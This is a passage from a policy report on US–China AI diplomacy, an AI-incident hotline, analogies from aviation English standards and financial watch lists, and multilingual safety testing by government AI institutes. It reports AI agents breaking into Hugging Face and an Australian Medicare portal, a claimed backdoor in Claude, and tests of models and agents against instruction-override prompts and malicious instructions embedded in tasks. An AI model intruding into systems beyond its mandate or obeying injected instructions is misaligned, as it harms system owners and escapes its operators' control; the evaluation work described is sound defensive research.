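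A second reported result, an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI, is even weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to Trump's interview with NBC, in which he added that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance is an aggregator, and neither the Reuters report nor the Chinese account contains the phrase. Trump may well have used it, since Reuters reports that earlier in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But an interview remark that leaves "minimum" undefined is not an agreement with specific obligations.

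It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as due. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of AI officials. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the round. If so, the dialogue's first scheduled meeting produced no published exchange on testing and no published rules for the channel.

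### Two names and no definition of an incident

The September announcements describe the same arrangements in different words. In the table, the American wording comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
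|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | a dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI-related incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | not given | not given |

The White House added that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's report mentions no such agreement, and Chinese state media have not adopted the term. In their English account of Shenzhen, Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi talks about "artificial intelligence".

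The difference is probably harmless while the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general. It could matter later, because a channel for "superintelligence" in the stricter sense would exclude the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face. A government could then use the narrower meaning to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident. Negotiators could prevent this by stating in one sentence that both terms cover the same systems.

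The word "incident" is a bigger problem because it could cover very different events. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November he spoke of "serious" ones. A theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might threaten national security without endangering the public, while a faulty model that shut down a hospital might endanger the public without threatening national security. Washington could argue that large-scale distillation by Chinese companies is an incident, and Beijing could say the same of the backdoor it claims to have found in Claude. If the channel carried such accusations, the exchanges would soon resemble any other diplomatic dispute.

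The announcements also don't specify whether warnings are mandatory, how soon they must be given, or whether they cover military systems. The Soviet–American accident agreement of 1971, by contrast, required an immediate warning. EconoTimes notes that no public statement specifies who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Unofficial work, such as the comparison of American and Chinese glossaries by Brookings and the Tsinghua centre, could fill part of the gap. Only the Chinese entry on "loss of control" includes the spread of weapons knowledge to extremists. If the channel used the American definition, it would need a separate category for a Chinese model that helped extremists with a biological weapon. Both definitions might exclude an agent that broke into a foreign computer while its operators could still switch it off.

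The glossaries are therefore a better starting point for discussion than for a reporting rule. They explain what experts mean by a term, but a duty officer needs to know whether an incident warrants a call to the other side. In an interview with Lim and Kok, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, suggested something closer to a reporting rule, with named points of contact, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Before the New York talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start with basic terms such as "frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Neither September announcement defines that term.

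### Why a government might stay silent

A government that warns a rival about an AI incident gives it a chance to limit the damage and lowers the risk that it will mistake an accident for an attack. But the warning also reveals that the sender or one of its companies lost control of a system, and perhaps how. That invites blame, demands for compensation and new restrictions.

Public health offers an example of this problem. On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported the coronavirus variant soon named Omicron to the World Health Organization. Within two days, Britain and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa, and many other countries did the same. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's report, so South Africa was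 not the only country with cases when it reported.

South African scientists still reported further variants in 2022. One reason may be that staying silent would have achieved little, since laboratories elsewhere would soon have found the variants. An AI incident can leave far fewer traces than a new variant does.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let R be the cost of reporting an incident, B the damage that a warning prevents, and F the cost of being caught hiding it, including the risk that the victim took it for an attack. If the chance of discovery is p, reporting pays when

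R − B < pF, or p > (R − B)/F.

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 4, B is 1 and F is 6. A government should then report only if the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. If other states halve the penalty for honest reports, so that R is 2, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. Doubling the penalty for concealment instead lowers it only to 25 percent. With these numbers, halving the penalty for reporting encourages disclosure more than doubling the penalty for concealment. But a rival will find it hard to promise leniency, because voters and legislators may demand a response to an incident whatever the diplomats have agreed.

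The calculation assumes that the government knows about the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Until a company discovers and discloses a breach, its government has nothing to pass on. Australia is a close ally of the United States, and a company would presumably be no quicker to volunteer such a breach if the victim were Chinese.

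The September announcements don't require companies to tell their own governments about incidents, and American law doesn't obviously make up for this. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but Asia Society explains that participation is voluntary and the scheme focuses on cyber capabilities. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, questions whether the two countries would use the channel effectively. Lim and Kok also see the absence of private companies as a gap.

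The Medicare case also shows why incidents should not be judged only by the harm they do. If an American AI agent had entered a Chinese health portal and caused equally little damage, Chinese investigators would have found an intrusion from the United States into a government database of medical records, which would look a lot like espionage. The incidents most worth reporting to a rival are those that resemble an attack, even if nobody is hurt, and a threshold based only on damage would miss the harmless ones.

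The burden of reporting would also be uneven. Leading American companies run most of their best models on servers they control, so they can examine what an agent did. China's models are almost all open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, and anyone who downloads one can modify and run it without the developer's knowledge. China could therefore comply in good faith and still have few incidents to report, while the United States reported many embarrassing ones. American officials might conclude that China was cheating. The channel would need to record which incidents each government can reasonably be expected to see.

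A warning can also go unanswered, as American calls did in 2001. Lim and Kok recall that American officials also could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington said was an accident. The Chinese government may have had little wish to hear Washington's explanation while the Chinese public was angry.

### What kind of talks these should be

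American experts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange between technical specialists, with no bargaining. They would begin with a short list of dangers: AI that helps with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would explain how it tests for these dangers and how it responds to them, and would adopt better methods because they were useful at home. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. Triolo expects no arms control but thinks the two governments could define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and military escalation.

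Several Chinese proposals are close to the most modest American one. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on safety evaluation, work on terminology, and joint or parallel exercises in responding to imagined incidents. Sun says an incident mechanism requires both countries to acknowledge that they are vulnerable, but does not require strategic trust. This agreement between experts makes a limited exchange look feasible. It is weaker evidence of what officials will do, since Chinese and American scholars who attend the same conferences may agree with each other more than their governments do.

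The more ambitious proposals would be hard to achieve through this kind of dialogue. A red line for model theft, for example, would require a way to determine who had stolen a model, and the two governments already disagree about distillation. Exchanging test methods is also difficult because, as RAND noted, a test for dangerous abilities can help a rival build them. But officials can choose which methods to share and stop if the exchange becomes one-sided.

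George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, judged the New York meeting a success because the two sides agreed to keep talking, and said substance would come only after they had built trust. Harjani, however, expects little change in the competition itself, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, likewise thinks a broad agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. These views are largely compatible, because an incident line can prevent a misunderstanding without slowing either side down, just as the Moscow–Washington hotline did not stop either side from building missiles.

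Asia Society raises a more practical concern, that neither government has a single institution with both the ability to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, responsibility is spread across the Commerce Department's testing centre, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and several White House offices. Responsibility in China is similarly scattered. Asia Society expects a flexible set of arrangements to take at least one or two years to emerge. On this view, support from the two presidents is enough to open a channel, but not enough for officials on either side to make good use of it.

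### The Treasury, tariffs and chips

Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, which Trump had assigned to him. Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player in AI and that Bessent has a small staff. But Trump listens to Bessent, who also meets He Lifeng regularly, and the scheduled trade talks oblige both sides to meet. Without them, the AI dialogue might have lapsed, as the Geneva channel did.

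The trade talks also give each government a reason to keep meeting when relations worsen. They cover tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side, and in September the leaders extended a truce in their tariff war. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The summit went ahead, as the New York meeting had after the distillation accusations. In 2023, by contrast, Beijing refused even a telephone call after the United States shot down its balloon. Trade probably explains part of the difference, so a breakdown in trade could also damage the AI talks.

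Washington could also use chip controls as a bargaining tool, relaxing them in return for Chinese restraint or threatening to tighten them, as Salib's argument for "throttling" implies. The November restrictions don't seem to have been used this way, because no public account ties them to a demand about AI security. Bessent also could not easily have traded them away, since the Treasury runs the dialogue but Commerce writes the chip rules. He had also voiced differences with the commerce secretary over the rules, though he played down those differences after Shenzhen.

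It is hard to know how much Beijing would value an offer of chips. The most advanced chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was building up its own industry, but he has an interest in suggesting that American controls cost little in lost sales. Washington's decision to close off Chinese companies' access to rented computing power suggests it thinks they still want better chips than they can buy or make at home.

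MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks, and they reject a deal in which China restricts open-source models in exchange for better chips. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, agrees that the safety talks should not cover them. This separation makes sense for an incident line because both countries want to avoid an accidental conflict, and if warnings depended on chip licences, every licensing dispute would put the warnings at risk.

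A limit on frontier AI would be different, because complying with it would deprive China of the chance to catch up. Beijing has objected to safety measures that would do this, and Chen told Lim and Kok that Beijing regards American "zero sum" thinking as the main obstacle. A government that expects the chip controls to stay in place whatever it does has little reason to accept a limit as well. Negotiators who wanted a limit would probably have to discuss chips eventually.

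The tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, and its fate now appears to depend on the next Trump–Xi meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce lapses, the AI dialogue will face its first serious test, because the American and Chinese officials who lead it will also be the ones fighting over tariffs.

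## Civil aviation: a working language, audits and market access

The US–China incident channel has no agreed definition of an incident. Civil aviation had to agree on a vocabulary much earlier, because pilots who cross borders must understand strangers over a poor radio link, often within seconds. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets common rules. Rivals mostly follow them, partly because airlines from a country that falls short can lose access to foreign markets.

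### Two accidents

On the evening of 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52 from Colombia was running low on fuel near New York. Controllers had made it circle on three separate occasions in bad weather, for 77 minutes in all. "I think we need priority," the first officer told them in English. He added that the plane could wait about five more minutes and could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport. A second controller, who was arranging the next stage of the flight by telephone, missed the remark about Boston and so did not pass it on.

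The next controllers treated the flight as routine. After a failed attempt to land, the captain told the first officer to tell the controllers they had an emergency. The first officer radioed that they were "running out of fuel" and assured the captain that he had passed the message on. A controller then proposed a detour of about fifteen miles and asked whether they had enough fuel for it. "I guess so, thank you very much," the first officer replied. The engines began to fail about six minutes later, and 73 of the 158 people on board died.

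The American investigators' report, NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), attributes the crash mainly to the crew's poor fuel management and failure to declare an emergency, and partly to the lack of standard terms for low fuel. Boeing's bulletins advised crews to request "priority" when fuel was low, and an Avianca captain testified that instructors trained at Boeing thought controllers treated "priority" and "emergency" alike. The controllers said they would have responded at once to "emergency" or "Mayday". Board member Christopher Hart dissented on the lack of standard terms, arguing that adequate words existed and the pilots had failed to use them. US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes* reproduces his statement.

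The standard words existed, as Hart said, but a standard word works only if both sides have learned what it obliges them to do. The NTSB wanted American regulators and ICAO to write a glossary of precise terms. "Emergency low fuel", for example, might mean that 20 minutes of fuel remained. An AI incident channel could define its terms in the same way, which would leave a duty officer far less to judge than a word like "serious" does.

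On 12 November 1996 a Saudi Boeing 747 leaving Delhi collided with an arriving Kazakh cargo plane near Charkhi Dadri, killing all 349 people on both aircraft. The controller had assigned the Saudi plane 14,000 feet and the Kazakh plane 15,000, and had warned the Kazakh crew about oncoming traffic. The Kazakh plane descended to 14,000 feet anyway.

*Report of Court of Inquiry on Mid-Air Collision* (Lahoti, 1997), by the judge who led India's inquiry, identifies four factors behind the descent: the Kazakh pilot's inadequate English, which led to misinterpretation of the controller's instructions; poor leadership; a casual and badly coordinated crew; and the absence of standard call-outs in the cockpit. A radio operator, not a pilot, had handled all the calls to Delhi. About four seconds before the collision, someone in the cockpit, apparently the same man, urged the crew to get back to 15,000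 feet, so at least one person on board seems to have understood the instruction. The Avianca crew had also communicated badly among themselves in Spanish, so better English alone might not have prevented either accident.

### A common language and its tests

Lahoti recommended that ICAO find ways to make states ensure their crews' proficiency in English. ICAO's assembly first decided to address the problem in September 1998, according to ICAO (2007). By then pilots and controllers already had a code of standard phrases with fixed meanings and a predictable order. States may let their controllers speak the local language, but every ground station that serves international routes must offer English on request. The disadvantage is that a foreign pilot may not understand the crews of nearby aircraft.

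Standard phrases can't cover every unusual event, so in 2003 ICAO also set a minimum standard for plain language. *Air Safety, Language Assessment Policy, and Policy Implementation* (Alderson, 2009) describes a six-level scale that covers pronunciation, grammar, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction. Pilots and controllers on international routes need at least Level 4. At that level, errors rarely obscure the meaning, but comprehension may slow down when something unexpected happens. ICAO recommends retesting people at Level 4 every three years, while a Level 6 certificate lasts for life.

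Many states were not ready by the deadline of 5 March 2008. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reports that the international federation of controllers' associations asked ICAO to hold late states accountable. ICAO's assembly instead urged members to accept pilots from late states until March 2011, provided those states published plans for catching up. In 2010 it asked for continued flexibility towards states that were making progress. It also told members not to use decisions about late states to gain an economic advantage.

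Compliance remained patchy. In October 2008, by Alderson's count, 53 of 195 aviation authorities said they complied, 89 said they did not, and 53 had given no details. By January 2013, 81 states had reported compliance, according to ICAO's *Implementation Status of English Language Proficiency Requirements* (2013), which puts effective implementation of the language provisions at about 68 percent.

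A certificate was also weak evidence that its holder spoke adequate English. Alderson surveyed 74 organisations and individuals whose tests appeared to be used for licensing, received only 22 relevant responses, and concluded that several tests deserved little confidence. In 2013 ICAO described language testing as "largely unregulated". Clark's *Aviation English Research Project* (2017), a study for Britain's aviation regulator, found grounds to suspect cheating in exams and certificates granted as favours without any test. Clark also thought Level 4 was too low, and criticised native English speakers for straying from the standard phrases.

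Poor English contributed to accidents that killed more than 1,100 people between 1976 and 2000, according to ICAO figures in AVweb's *Poor English Skills Deadly, ICAO Says*. It is harder to tell how much the new rules helped, because major accidents are rare and have several causes. Clark also found that British pilots and controllers under-report language problems, so a fall in reports would be weak evidence of improvement.

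### Audits and access to the American market

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors examine a state's aviation laws, crew licensing and ability to resolve safety problems, and ICAO publishes the results. States that do badly can get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

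ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the penalties come from other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and puts each in Category 1 if it meets them or Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can generally keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards.

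Downgrades have changed how governments regulate. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, and India hired more inspectors and regained the top rating, Category 1, in April 2015. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021, amended its aviation law and recovered the rating in September 2023. Both countries had airlines that wanted to expand in the American market. These cases show that a downgrade can lead a government to improve its regulator, although they don't show how many accidents the changes prevented. A country whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States has much less reason to respond.

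### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, applies similar pressure through finance. It assesses countries' controls on money laundering and terrorist financing and puts those with serious weaknesses on a "grey" list or a harsher "black" list. Banks and investors treat a listing as a warning. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Some of this very large effect may reflect problems that the listed countries already had.

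The share of countries in compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Much of that figure reflects whether countries have the right laws. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested what happens in practice. Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries, and asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for the proper identification that international standards require. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

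This result suggests that outside pressure had changed practice as well as paperwork in the tax havens, which had faced the most pressure, but had less effect in the powerful countries that wrote the standards. The experiment took place before most of the rise to 76 percent, and FATF has since begun to assess results as well as laws, using 11 intended outcomes.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines these models in a proposal for an International AI Organization. The organization would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met an agreed standard, and would not cover military AI. In one version, a certified country would require licences for models that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced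 chips.

Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so a government that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own certificate. This would give governments a reason to punish cheats, which they ordinarily prefer to leave to others because it also hurts the country that does it. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) to support the link to trade. It found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left, others might follow.

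Under the proposal, national regulators would inspect their own companies, so a country with leading developers would not have to open them to foreign inspectors. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies and avoid the cost of building an agency. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major powers could start the regime and use their trade policies to get the rest to join.

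### Who has the market power

The FAA's ratings work because many airlines want to fly to the United States. In AI, the United States and its allies have comparable power over advanced chips, but China has a large market of its own, and its companies release many of their models for free.

Suppose, for example, that a third country would lose 10 units if all foreign AI markets closed to it. The American-led group accounts for 4 of those units, China for 2.5 and other countries for the rest. Meeting the standard would cost the country 3 units.

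| Who backs certification | Gain from joining | Cost of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Washington's group and China | 6.5 | 3 | Join |
| Washington's group only | 4 | 3 | Join |
| Washington's group, while China shuts out countries that join | 4 | 5.5 | Stay out |

The American-led group can therefore succeed without China, but probably not if China actively opposes it. Countries with close ties to China would be the first to stay out.

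An import ban would also be hard to enforce. Officials can turn a plane away at the border, but they cannot see which model helped design a pump or write the software in a car. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would have to develop further. If China were uncertified, the ban would hurt the many American companies that build on Chinese models, and they would lobby against it.

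The threat to withhold chips has lost some of its force against China because Washington already restricts them. Similarly, when the FAA downgraded Russia's rating in April 2022, Russian airlines lost little because the United States had already closed its airspace to them after the invasion of Ukraine. A certificate might still attract Beijing if it restored access to the best chips. But Trager and colleagues would make certification a necessary condition for such exports, not a sufficient one, so China could meet the standard and still be denied the chips.

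### What an auditor could check

The science of testing AI models is much younger than aviation auditing, which can draw on decades of accident investigations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that rewording a prompt can significantly alter a model's results, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They quote a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Results can also vary with the language of the test, a problem that governments' AI institutes have examined together.

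An auditor could still assess the regulator by checking whether officials learn of large training runs in advance, whether they have the power and staff to stop a dangerous release, and whether companies protect their model weights from theft. ICAO's auditors ask similar questions about aviation authorities. The resulting certificate would mean that a country supervised its developers, and governments should not treat it as proof that the models were safe. Governments under pressure to show compliance with the aviation language requirements accepted poor tests, and a government that wanted to keep exporting AI would be tempted to do the same.

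Some standards would also expose secrets. To set a sensible limit on training compute, officials need to know how efficient the best training methods have become, and a company that had found a tenfold improvement would not want a rival government to hear of it. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency. After inspectors discovered secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began using intelligence from governments and let only a few staff see it. Trager and colleagues still expect governments to hold back some information.

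### Rating the United States and China

Washington and Beijing both accept ICAO's audits. They have similar interests in aviation, since each wants its citizens to arrive safely and its airlines to fly abroad. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more in AI, and that a government might use the organisation to learn about a rival's companies. They suggest reserving seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. Reserved seats might persuade the two governments to join, but would also help them block a bad rating.

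FATF's experience with the United States is not encouraging. In 2016 its assessors gave the country their lowest grade for identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF never put it on one of its lists. Congress required companies to report their owners in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025. A smaller country that reversed a reform like this would have had to worry about its access to foreign banks.

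An honest AI audit might also embarrass the United States more than China, since only China requires companies to file models with a national regulator before release. But American officials would object to any certificate that seemed to endorse Chinese censorship, so the auditors would have to ignore much of what the Chinese regulator does.

Washington and Beijing might find it easier to agree on a short minimum standard without rating each other. The standard could require developers to protect model weights and to notify their home regulator before large training runs. Each government would then decide which third countries met it, much as each now applies ICAO's standards to foreign aviation. Without an impartial outside auditor, each could favour its friends. ICAO saw the same danger when it told its members not to profit from other states' late compliance with the language rules.

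## Joint testing and shared research by governments' AI institutes

Governments would need tests whose results they all accept before they could certify each other's AI regulation. Nine countries and the European Union have worked on such tests since 2024 through a network of government institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the network mainly shows how friendly governments cooperate, which should be easier than cooperation between rivals. Beijing has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organisation, which grew from 29 signatories to 38 in the month after its founding in July 2026, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington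 tells countries to choose* (2026).

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) notes that the members promised at their first meeting to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate". Each member decides what is appropriate, so the promise is almost impossible to break.

In late 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name fits the work, since the members study how to test models and have no joint power to approve or ban them. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice.

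### A test in ten languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test in November 2024 and a larger exercise followed in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the part that examined whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. Singapore's institute led it. The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Anyone can download both, so the institutes did not have to ask a company for access or protect its secrets.

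The English test set had about 700 prompts. Some were harmless, and others asked the model to help with privacy violations, intellectual property violations, violent crime or non-violent crime. The largest group, 251 prompts, were attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. The institutes translated all or part of the set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used machine and human translation, and native speakers checked the results.

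Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia ran separate tests in Japanese and Mandarin. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people did the same. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese and Farsi answers, for example, and Kenya's graded the Kiswahili ones. When people and the judge model disagreed, the human verdict counted.

On average, people found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The first model scored above 80 percent in every language and the second above 60 percent, and no language fell more than about 10 to 15 percent below English. Safeguards were strongest for intellectual property and weakest against attempts to override a model's instructions, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percent below the best language for one model and 14 percent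 below it for the other.

Automated judging matters because no institute has the resources for people to read every answer in every language. It worked much better in some languages than in others.

| Language | Human–machine disagreement | What the graders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | The judge model accepted many answers that people rejected |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Some answers were incoherent or switched into English |
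| Mandarin | 10.6% | Some answers gave a warning and then harmful details |
| Farsi | 8.9% | The judge model missed refusals that did not open the answer |
| French | 8.3% | The judge model sometimes treated a warning as enough |
| Korean | 6.7% | Human reviewers also disagreed with each other |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | The models mostly answered in Mandarin or English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | Many answers mixed Kiswahili and English |
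| Malay | 5% or less | The models confused Malay with similar languages |
| English | 5% or less | Most disagreements concerned privacy |

These percentages are not precise. The French team, for example, found that the judge model's ratings matched people's in 97 percent of cases on whether an answer was acceptable, but less often on whether it was a refusal.

Japan's figures show how much a measured failure rate can depend on whether people or a model judge the answers. People found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, and the judge model flagged only 41 of those. For the other model, it flagged 11 of the 30 answers that people had found unacceptable. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. A regulator who relied on the judge model alone would have put the first model's failure rate at about 10 percent, half the rate people found.

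Human grading had problems too. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. According to the Japanese team, graders could see which model had produced an answer and the judge model's verdict on it, which may have influenced them.

Differences in law also caused problems. The Cantonese graders worked in Canada and applied Canadian law. One prompt about copyright infringement concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Eliot's work left copyright in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Even a perfectly translated prompt does not give comparable results if the conduct it describes is illegal in one country and legal in another. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture rather than translating them literally, running tests several times, grading blind, and using more categories than "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

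### Testing agents

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

The first set used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Two models acted as agents and could call simulated tools, such as an email program. Some tasks asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the request was harmless, but the agent came across a malicious instruction while carrying it out and passed by not following it. The remaining tasks were ambiguous or risky in a way the user had not noticed. For instance, if the user asked the agent to email someone and two people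 had that name, the agent was supposed to check which one the user meant.

The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46 percent. The smaller one passed between 14 and 35 percent, averaging 23 percent. These scores are far below those in the earlier test, though that test used different models and topics. Overall, scores were slightly higher in English, but only because the larger model did better in it.

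An agent could fail a task without being dangerous. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. Translation caused more failures, since a translator might change a name in the task but not in the tool the agent needed. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points between languages is only about three tasks.

The institutes had learned from the earlier exercise and did not show the human graders the automated verdicts. They also used two judge models instead of one. The first model's verdicts differed from the human graders' in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the second's in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judge models were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin,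 though, both were stricter than the human graders.

Human graders disagreed about the right answer on some tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably disagree too, so the institutes would have to agree on what counts as a pass for each such task before testing.

In the cybersecurity tests, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open models the same puzzles and then varied the settings. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate most. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped. But results varied a lot between attempts. One model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in one set on some attempts but not others, and the other model was inconsistent on 39. Two governments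 that each ran such a test once could therefore get different results even if both were honest. The uncertainty levelled off after about five attempts, yet the main results in the fraud tests and the ten-language test came from a single run.

### Who runs the tests

The members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every institute's role in the three exercises and found that the leaders also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Several other institutes ran some tests of their own, but Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any exercise. Kenya did write ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, though others ran and scored them, and its staff co-authored both reports.

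Kenya thus gained some influence over which dangers the network examined, but not the ability to repeat the tests by itself. Automated scoring was least reliable for Kiswahili and for two languages of India, which is not a member of the network. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the weak scoring, and they cannot tell whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. A friendly government may accept Singapore's or Britain's results, but China would presumably insist on running the models itself.

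The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, although the cybersecurity tests used software from the American institute. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published since. The network's published tests therefore predate the break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, and nobody can tell from them how the more capable agents of 2026 would behave.

### Reasons to share and reasons to withhold

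An institute that belongs to the network can use other members' work instead of repeating it, and needs fewer native speakers of its own. It can also shape how others test, as Singapore did by writing the grading guide that every institute used in the ten-language exercise. Thurnherr adds that if governments agree on what to test, companies can spend their effort on safety rather than on conflicting demands. Agreement also gives developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards.

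The British and American institutes risk more by sharing information than most members of the network, because they work with companies that build frontier AI. If they passed on a company's secrets, that company might stop cooperating with them. A leak could also help a rival state catch up or show criminals what a model can do. Thurnherr therefore suggests that an institute ask whether information might be proprietary, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. If both answers are no, the institute should share it. If either answer is yes, the institute should withhold it from the network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. In unclear cases, the decision depends on the government's priorities.

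By this reasoning, the institutes should share testing standards and software, as well as lessons about how to set up an institute. They should be more careful with detailed test methods and test results for released models. They should normally withhold model weights, access to unreleased models, and test results for those models.

Thurnherr argues that institutes should freely share definitions of an AI incident but withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, even from friendly governments. The US–China channel has so far done the reverse, and it still has no published definition of an incident. However, a warning does not need much technical detail, and Thurnherr accepts that institutes could share less detailed reports.

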